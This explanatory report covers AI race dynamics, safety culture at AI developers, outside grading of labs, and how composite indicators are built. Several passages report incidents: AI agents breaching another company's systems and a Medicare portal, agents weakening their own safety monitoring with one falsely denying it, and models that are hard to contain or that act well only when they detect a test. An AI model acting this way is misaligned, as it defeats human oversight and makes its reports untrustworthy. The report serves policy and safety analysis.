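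Real companies can react to one another, which is a bigger problem for the original result. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. They find that cooperation is harder if firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that stops cooperating can build a large lead before its rival notices. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so this setup seems closer to their situation than one in which each firm chooses only once.

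The effect of information about a rival probably depends on its content. Learning that a rival is at almost the same stage gives a company a reason to hurry, while proof that the rival has stopped makes it safer for the company to stop too.

A safety warning can signal to rivals that a developer's project is advanced. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) starts from the fact that advanced projects produce alarming test results more often than early ones. A company might think there is a 50% chance that its rival's project is advanced. If 60% of advanced projects and 20% of early ones find something dangerous, a public warning from the rival should raise that estimate to 75%. The company may then speed up, even though the warning was meant to make everyone careful. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raises the same concern and suggests that developers could report whether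 a model has passed a high threshold instead of publishing detailed scores.

### Is mistrust enough to keep a race going?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this description stops being accurate once the danger is high enough.

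In this example, winning the race has a value of 1, losing to a rival −1, and losing control of the AI −9. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one side's expected payoff for two estimates of the chance that the winner loses control.

| What happens | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
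| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| This side pauses, the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so an agreement to pause would need penalties. At 20%, each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will. With these payoffs, the switch happens at 10%. Game theorists call the second case a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

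Even at 20%, a side that expects its rival to build should build too, since −1.8 is better than −2.6. So two developers who both think the race is a terrible idea may continue only because they don't trust each other. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and replied "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

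In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this mistrust between two firms, each of which suspects that the other might be reckless and never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster is certain. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, two sensible firms almost never race forever.

The hopeful conclusion depends on both sides taking the danger seriously. A government that considers extinction a hoax still faces the incentives in the 5% column, or a more extreme version of them. Companies may also race even if they expect the result to be bad on balance. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that this happens when there are enough competitors. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

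### How companies behaved in 2025 and 2026

Some companies have cut precautions, as the models predict. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. That month it also revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This ties OpenAI's precautions to those of its rivals, which closely resembles the mechanism in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

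In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Their finding doesn't establish why the companies changed their policies, and some of the old policies may have been badly designed. But a company that pauses loses the most ground when its rivals keep going, so the fact that four rivals all weakened or dropped this kind of promise suggests that competition may have contributed.

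OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a developer can slow down despite competition. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks because the model had failed in new ways that pre-release tests had missed. In August, the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

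Under the simple model, a team in a tight race shouldn't pause. OpenAI did, perhaps because recklessness can hurt a developer in ways the model leaves out. Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's chief executive also said the company would delay going public until it could make "confident safety decisions", although Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

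The pauses covered only part of OpenAI's work, and they followed visible failures. They show that a company under heavy competitive pressure can halt some of its training for two weeks, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a year over a danger that hadn't yet materialised, which is roughly what the abandoned promises were about.

### What would count as race pressure?

A good measure of race pressure would capture how a company's precautions change after a rival's launch. For example, a company might normally test a model for 60 days, but for only 25 if a competitor has launched something in the previous month. That 35-day gap is better evidence of race pressure than a short average testing time, which could also result from automation. Calculating the gap requires knowing when training finished, when outside testers got access and when the model came out, but companies seldom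 publish all three dates.

Other useful signs are the share of computing power that goes to safety work and clauses that let a company drop a safeguard when a rival does. Public statements about competition are less useful, since a company can blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway.

It would also help to know how much a company gains by being early. The economist Li Gan models this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the paper's main example, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two equally advanced competitors therefore has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. Gan chose 2.5 so that companies in the model would race at an assumed speed. A researcher could instead try to estimate the number from how many customers switch after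 each release.

### Fewer developers or a common rule?

Gan models companies' progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then calculates what would happen under other arrangements.

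| Arrangement | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three companies under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The common rule sets one pace for all the companies, chosen to maximise their combined value. It slows them so much because it removes the prize for being first. When three companies race, they go so fast that if all of them delayed by another month, the chance of survival would improve by about 8.3%, for example from 25% to 27%. Under the common rule, they slow down until another month's delay would improve it by only 0.25%.

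The percentages depend heavily on the scenario, but having fewer competitors also reduces racing in Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models, with some exceptions. This creates a conflict with the previous condition, because merging companies concentrates power.

A common rule can reduce racing without removing any company, which makes it easier to reduce racing without concentrating power. Suppose three racing developers have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and, if they don't, a 5% chance that one of them seizes lasting power. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. A merger that cut the risk of disaster to 14% would improve on this only if the chance of a seizure of power stayed below about 12%. A rule that cut the risk of disaster to 14% and left all three developers in place would raise the chance of avoiding both to 82%.

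Whoever enforces the limit also gains power, but the power to slow every company down is less dangerous than sole control of the most capable AI. Critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies, so newcomers would need a fair chance to enter under the same limit. Having several developers under one binding limit therefore seems better than an unrestricted race or a monopoly, and mergers make sense mainly where nobody can enforce a limit.

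### Proposals for escaping the race

Armstrong and colleagues favour joint projects, which reduce the number of teams and the enmity between them. However, such projects risk concentrating power, and developers who distrust one another are the least likely to agree on who should run them. A government could instead start its own cautious project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can encourage private companies to be more careful, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But the government might later use its project to race another country.

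A single company could also slow down and hope that others follow. The models differ on how much rivals would slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the company's commitment is convincing. Gan finds that they slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

Verified agreements would let each developer check that the others had slowed down, perhaps by inspecting data centres. In a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to slow down if the others do, this assurance might be all they need. The main objection is that inspectors could be too slow. In *Racing to Ruin*, if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race forever. Faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, although very fast detection solves this problem.

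Politics is another obstacle. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. In Gan's model, even forcing every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety work from 5% to 25% would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because companies would respond by racing harder. An American agreement also wouldn't cover Chinese developers, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down calls to cooperate with them.

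Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately. No company could then get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. But criminals and foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

Finally, developers could agree to share the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to analyse a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If two companies care only about money, and the winner must give the loser 30% of its profits and keeps 70%, enmity falls from 1 to 1 − 0.3/0.7, or 0.57. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.35, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 65%. An equal split would remove the reason to race. But a winner with overwhelmingly powerful AI might break its promise, and a share of the profits would do little to reassure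 a government that fears military domination.

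## How does safety culture in AI companies affect the risk?

Safety culture is a company's shared attitudes and habits towards danger. It is a large part of why two AI companies with the same rivals and deadlines may treat a strange test result very differently. At one, an engineer reports the result and a manager delays the launch until someone understands it, while at the other, the engineer decides that it is probably nothing. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) traces the term to the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that nuclear plants needed more than formal procedures.

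A warning prevents harm only if someone notices it, reports it, convinces a manager that it matters and gets the manager to act. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a company acts on 0.9^4, or 66%, of its warnings. If each step works 70% of the time, the company acts on only 24%, even if nobody there is reckless.

### Five habits of reliable organisations

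Some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. Researchers including Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe found five habits in them, and AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, lists the same five for hospitals:

- preoccupation with failure, which means treating small errors as possible signs of a larger weakness;
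- reluctance to simplify, which means examining each odd event afresh instead of reaching for a familiar explanation;
- sensitivity to operations, which means knowing what is actually happening where people do the work;
- commitment to resilience, which means preparing to catch and recover from the errors that get through;
- deference to expertise, which means letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

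*Managing the Unexpected*, from the University of Michigan, explains that preoccupation with failure is most useful when things are going well, because success makes people overconfident and less willing to hear opposing views. This preoccupation is also tiring and hard to keep up, because people at reliable organisations assume that each day will be a bad one, according to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*.

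In an AI company with these habits, staff would investigate a model that lied in a minor test, even if the lie harmed nobody, and they would check before blaming the test's design. Managers would know how engineers really use the model, including any shortcuts. The company would have practised shutting the model down, and the junior researcher who understood the result best could delay a launch. Alarm fatigue makes all these habits harder to keep, because people who see many false alarms start to ignore warnings.

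It is less certain that the habits cause the good records. *High reliability organizations* (2019) asks whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality". Researchers mostly chose organisations with few accidents and then looked for what those organisations had in common. Organisations with many accidents might have had some of the same habits, but a study of successes alone wouldn't show this.

### How NASA got used to a warning

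On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, which rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers had known for years that the gas could erode the rings. They added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Before the launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but lacked enough data to persuade the managers.

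The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance". Her *System Effects* describes a series of decisions that each made sense at the time. A flight with eroded rings was often followed by one with little or no damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage looked like a fluke. Once damage became common, it looked like the machine's normal behaviour. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the rings were not a threat, and by 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. The presidential commission that investigated wrote that NASA had taken growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time".

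People throughout NASA knew about the erosion, but the officials who reviewed each launch relied on analysis by the project engineers, who had concluded that it was safe to fly. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and could not run their own tests. NASA halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it had a schedule to meet and a budget to win from Congress each year, so it did not halt them to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

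The commission asked for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they were checking. In 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and seven more people died when the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and engineers had grown used to that too. Vaughan worked on the investigation, which found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents.

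*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies accident research to AI, warns that safety culture is not a tool a company can deploy. NASA's failed reform supports this warning. A rule that lets someone stop a launch works only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

An AI company could gradually lower its standards in the same way. It might release a model despite a test result that would have stopped an earlier release, see no harm, and accept a slightly worse result next time. But Vaughan studied two disasters, and many organisations tolerate small faults for decades without a disaster, so the case shows how a bad culture can lead to an accident but not how often it does.

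### Does measured culture predict accidents?

To measure how safety culture affects risk, researchers need to score the culture of many workplaces and count what goes wrong at each. They usually give staff a questionnaire about "safety climate", meaning how employees see their employer's safety policies and practices. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of earlier studies of this kind.

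In summer 2010, Morrow and colleagues had 2,876 staff at 63 American nuclear power sites (97% of those operating) rate statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance that year and the next, including unplanned reactor shutdowns. In the table, a negative correlation means that workplaces with better scores had fewer problems.

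| Comparison | Source | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and later injuries | Beus and colleagues | 11 studies, combined sample of 448 | −0.24 |
| Injuries and later climate | Beus and colleagues | 10 studies, combined sample of 251 | −0.29 |
| Nuclear culture and shutdowns, same year | Morrow and colleagues | 63 sites | −0.37 |
| Nuclear culture and shutdowns, next year | Morrow and colleagues | 63 sites | −0.27 |
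| Nuclear culture and staff accidents, same year | Morrow and colleagues | 63 sites | 0.01 |
| Nuclear culture and staff accidents, next year | Morrow and colleagues | 63 sites | −0.25 (not significant) |

These relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.27 means culture scores account for about 7% of the variation between sites in the next year's shutdowns. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could be anywhere from nearly zero to about −0.49. However, 13 of the 22 correlations between the overall score and the performance measures were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Morrow and colleagues also summarise two other reviews, from 2006 and 2009, which found similar or somewhat stronger links between safety climate and accidents.

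Beus and colleagues found that injuries tended to be less common later when staff thought management was more committed to safety (a correlation of −0.30). Of the parts of safety climate they examined, only this one was reliably linked to later injuries across workplaces. The same plausibly applies to AI companies, since a researcher deciding whether to report a problem will probably think about what happened to the last person who did.

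None of this proves that better culture prevents accidents, because a well-funded plant might have both happier staff and newer equipment. Morrow and colleagues make no causal claim, partly because they surveyed each plant only once.

### Why staff surveys can mislead

The correlation of −0.29 in the table comes from research that counted injuries first and asked about culture afterwards. If two factories have identical habits but one has an accident through bad luck, its workers will think less of its safety and give it a lower score in a later survey. A researcher might then conclude that poor culture caused the accident, even though the score fell because of the accident. Similarly, staff may rate a careless company highly after several years without an accident.

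Surveys taken before an accident avoid this problem, but they can still be wrong. In 2013, a Dutch air force helicopter's rotor blades struck a light post a few weeks after members of its squadron completed a safety culture survey. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares the survey with the accident investigators' findings. The survey rated the squadron as very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and in how it handled rule-breaking, but the investigators named both as causes of the accident.

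Something similar happened on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared a 2003 staff survey there with investigations of a serious accident the following year. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues report that the survey's findings were again roughly the reverse of the investigators'. In the accident, gas from a well surrounded the platform but did not catch fire. About 35 people stayed behind and regained control, breaking several safety rules to do it (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Their improvisation is a good example of resilience, and a survey that scored people on obeying rules would have missed it.

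"Inversely predict" is too strong a conclusion from these cases. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered the survey, and researchers wrote about both surveys because an accident had followed, so the surveys don't show how many organisations with high scores had no accident. But they do show that a high score can coexist with the weaknesses it is supposed to rule out. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, similarly argues that questionnaires alone are not enough, after interviews and questionnaires on Norway's railways gave different results.

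### How well does this apply to AI?

Nuclear plants have well-understood designs, settled procedures and government inspectors, so a large part of good safety culture there is following the rules carefully. AI developers don't yet know which procedures would keep a much more capable system under control. A conscientious team could follow every rule and still miss the danger, particularly if a model behaved well whenever it detected a test.

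The nuclear results also show that success at one kind of safety can be a poor guide to success at another. Culture scores had no significant link with ordinary workplace accidents at the same plants. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a low rate of personal injuries had reassured managers. Similarly, a company that is good at stopping its chatbot from insulting customers may not be good at noticing that a model has started to deceive its developers.

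There are also too few AI companies for this kind of research. With nine companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Researchers can't correlate safety culture with global catastrophes either, because no AI company has caused one yet. Nuclear researchers also lacked disasters to study, so they studied unplanned shutdowns instead. The nearest equivalent for AI would be incidents in which systems evade their restrictions, if companies reported them consistently.

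The evidence from other industries suggests only that an AI company with a better safety culture will probably have fewer incidents of the kinds its staff understand. The case that safety culture also helps with dangers nobody has seen before rests mainly on reasoning about how people pass warnings through an organisation. That reasoning seems sound to the extent that there are warnings to notice.

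### How outsiders grade AI companies

The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture by visiting nuclear plants and reviewing their documents and procedures, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). People who assess AI companies from outside usually work from published documents, which a company can write without changing its practices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, one company scored 75% for having a strong risk culture because its framework mentions "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff.

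*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors judge whether a company actively searches for hidden weaknesses, not just whether it has policies. It describes a scale that runs from "pathological" cultures, full of blame and denial, to "generative" ones. The Dutch squadron's survey used a similar scale, which suggests that auditors should watch how people work instead of asking them to place themselves on the scale.

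The best-known outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment and existential safety. Seven experts in AI and AI governance then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

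| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

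Existential safety was the weakest domain. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, monitoring and control of the models it uses internally, safety research, and support for outside researchers. The top three companies did better than the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers, but the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at those three.

Nobody has a proven method for controlling systems much more capable than people, and the reviewers graded companies against an absolute standard, so even a company with an excellent culture might get a low mark. But a company can still decide to wait until such a method exists, and all four of the highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

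The overall grade is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because existential safety makes up only a sixth of it. Another sixth comes from current harms, a category that covers user privacy and the watermarking of AI-generated content. A company could therefore improve its overall grade without addressing the largest dangers.

### Do the grades reflect what companies do?

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful because it can't check their claims, and that relying on observable practices may lead it to undervalue safety culture. The indicators closest to culture are probably the three on whistleblowing, which is when employees report wrongdoing or danger. Companies' whistleblowing policies and practices sometimes differed. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone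 from criticising it. They also noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

Some of the most useful evidence concerns who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. NASA's safety staff were in much the same position. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished testing a model only after employees were already using it widely inside the company.

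Readers can't easily tell how much the reviewers agreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, lets reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and does not have every reviewer grade every domain. A company graded by six reviewers would average a C if all six gave it a C (2 points), but also if three gave it a B (3 points) and three gave it a D (1 point). The published comments include at least one such disagreement. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate on governance, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

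Several reviewers also campaign for stronger AI regulation or have warned publicly about extinction from AI. A panel less worried about AI would probably have given higher grades, but might well have ranked the companies similarly.

Missing survey answers are a bigger problem for the ranking. The institute sent all nine companies a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. They averaged 1.83 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and the other four averaged 0.58. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence and counts as one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered the previous survey and fell from fourth place to seventh when it didn't answer this one. Reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of children, so it isn't clear how much of its fall came from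 not answering.

These problems are not enough to explain the large gap between first and last place, but Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C are close enough that a few undisclosed facts about either company could reverse their order.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The reviewers could not have considered most of these cases when they gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company received in that category.

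One of the incidents involved a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of about three months is worrying even when little harm results, because the owner of a system cannot investigate or repair a breach it doesn't know about. The delay could mean that a company was slow to notice the incident, which better monitoring would help prevent, or slow to tell anyone, which only a change in attitudes or a legal duty would help prevent.

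OpenAI was quicker in October. On the 20th, it described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Admitting this is a small example of reluctance to simplify, since an explanation that made the behaviour sound harmless would have been more convenient for OpenAI.

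Publishing 19 embarrassing cases is evidence of some openness. A rival that has published none may have safer agents, or it may not have looked for such cases. If outsiders punish only the companies that disclose, those companies will have a reason to stop disclosing.

### What staff think

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

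OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. A company that cancels a release but runs thousands of its own agents on the model removes only some of the danger.

"Many employees" is imprecise, and people who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, these employees have seen models that outsiders have not, and those who own shares have a financial reason to want a release, which makes their doubts more credible.

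The doubts could reflect well or badly on the companies' safety cultures. Staff who openly debate whether to stop training are doing what reliable organisations encourage. But people often take concerns outside an organisation because they have given up on being heard by it. In the nuclear study, sites where staff reported less of a questioning attitude had more complaints to the government regulator. The correlation between questioning attitude and complaints was −0.41 in the same year and −0.48 in the next. Morrow and colleagues suggest that such complaints may show a loss of confidence in a plant's own procedures. Telling which explanation fits an AI company would require knowing whether employees first raised their doubts with managers, and what the managers did.

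### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees are more likely to raise concerns if they won't lose their jobs for it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the most advanced AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The law gives weaker protection to other staff, such as engineers on ordinary product teams.

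Companies' own policies could fill such gaps, but the institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and for checking that the system works.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protections have also covered people who report breaches of the Act.

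These duties might not have sped up disclosure in the Medicare case. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach that exposes records but injures nobody may fall outside it. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has to report it to California, which is of limited help to a foreign government.

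If the definitions were broad enough, outsiders could use the reports to measure parts of safety culture: how long a company takes to report an incident after discovering it, how often its staff find a problem before a victim or a journalist does, and how many internal warnings lead to a change. Independent audits, which Illinois's SB 315 requires, could check whether the reports are complete.

The number of incidents a company reports is much harder to interpret than how quickly it reports them. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and reports nine, while another has 20 and reports four. The second looks safer but has twice as many incidents and hides most of them. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. Reporting delays are a better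 measure because recording fewer incidents does not make a company's delays look shorter. However, the figures California will start publishing in 2027 will be anonymous and combined, so the public will not be able to compare companies' delays.

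## How can a societal condition be measured?

A reporting delay is an indicator, meaning something observable that stands in for a condition that nobody can observe directly. Market shares, forecasting scores and staff surveys are indicators too. Researchers can also combine several of them into a composite index, a single score like a company's overall grade in the AI Safety Index. Whatever the condition, building a good measure takes roughly five steps:

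1. define the condition;
2. explain how it could lead to harm;
3. choose indicators;
4. put the indicators on a common scale and weight them;
5. test the result against what actually happens.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a standard guide, covers much of this in more detail. Each step has its own typical mistake, and many researchers never reach the last step.

### From a definition to a score

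Suppose a health ministry wants to know how resilient its hospitals are to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It first has to decide what "resilient" means. The word could mean that attackers seldom get in, that hospitals keep treating patients during an attack, or that they recover quickly afterwards. The usual mistake is to leave the word vague, so that people accept the same score but disagree about what it measures. The ministry might choose to measure the share of urgent patients that hospitals could still treat in the week after losing access to their computers.

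The second step is to trace the path to harm. For example, attackers get into one hospital, their software spreads to others, staff lose access to records, and patients get the wrong treatment or none. People often skip this step and collect whatever data exist, so they may mistake a sign of higher risk for a sign of lower risk. A hospital that has put all its records online may look well run, but it has more to lose in an attack.

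The ministry can use the path to choose indicators. It could count how many hospitals restored their records from an offline backup in a drill last year, and how many had staff work a full shift on paper. The typical mistake at the third step is to count hospitals that have a written emergency plan, which is easier but less useful because a hospital can write a plan in an afternoon and never look at it again.

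Indicators come in different units, such as hours and percentages, so the ministry has to put them on one scale. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes a common method:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

When a low value is good, the scale must be reversed. Suppose hospitals in four regions take 4, 10, 12 and 200 hours to restore their records. The regions score 100, 97, 96 and 0. But the ministry might treat 200 hours as an outlier and replace it with the next-highest value, 12. This is one of the guide's suggestions for extreme values. The scores are then 100, 25, 0 and 0. The second region's score falls from 97 to 25, although its hospitals are no slower.

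The last step is to check whether regions with high scores do better in real attacks. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had checked few disaster indices against the damage disasters caused. As a result, officials often have no good reason to prefer one index to another.

### How weights decide a ranking

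In this example, two countries have scores on two indicators, and three reasonable methods combine them.

| | First indicator | Second indicator | Equal weights | Weights of 40% and 60% | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 | 56.6 |
| Country B | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 59 | 57.0 |

Country A ranks first with equal weights, but Country B ranks first with the other two methods. A leads whenever the first indicator gets more than about 45% of the weight, so the choice of weights can change the ranking even if neither country changes.

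The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so for Country A it is √(80 × 40). It is lower than the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. A country with scores of 100 and 0 has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 0.

The choice of method should depend on how the harm would happen. If hospitals need both good backups and staff who can restore them, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other, so the geometric mean is the better choice. If hospitals can get by with either quick backups or working on paper, the higher of the two scores may matter most, which would put Country A ahead again.

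Giving every indicator in an index equal weight still favors the subjects with more indicators. If an index has five indicators about hospitals and one about the power grid, hospitals count five times as much as the grid. A careful researcher would publish the ranking under several sets of weights and call two countries tied if their order changes from one set to another.

### Measuring how ready a country is for AI

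*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) adapted this approach to AI. Developers judge how dangerous a model is mostly by testing it, but the risk also depends on the society where people use it.

The framework has three parts. Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk, such as poverty or a weak state. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity consists of policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium and long term. The table gives some of the suggested indicators.

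| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use; share of businesses that have had cyber incidents | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; cybersecurity professionals; how widely people install security patches | Emergency health plans; medical stockpiles; training for first responders |
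| Adaptive capacity | Training of future cybersecurity staff; security standards for vital infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning for health emergencies |

Vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. Hospital beds come under vulnerability and medical stockpiles under coping capacity, though the same patients might need both on the same day. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did nothing in response. This would have separated the two more clearly, but they decided it would be too hard to measure.

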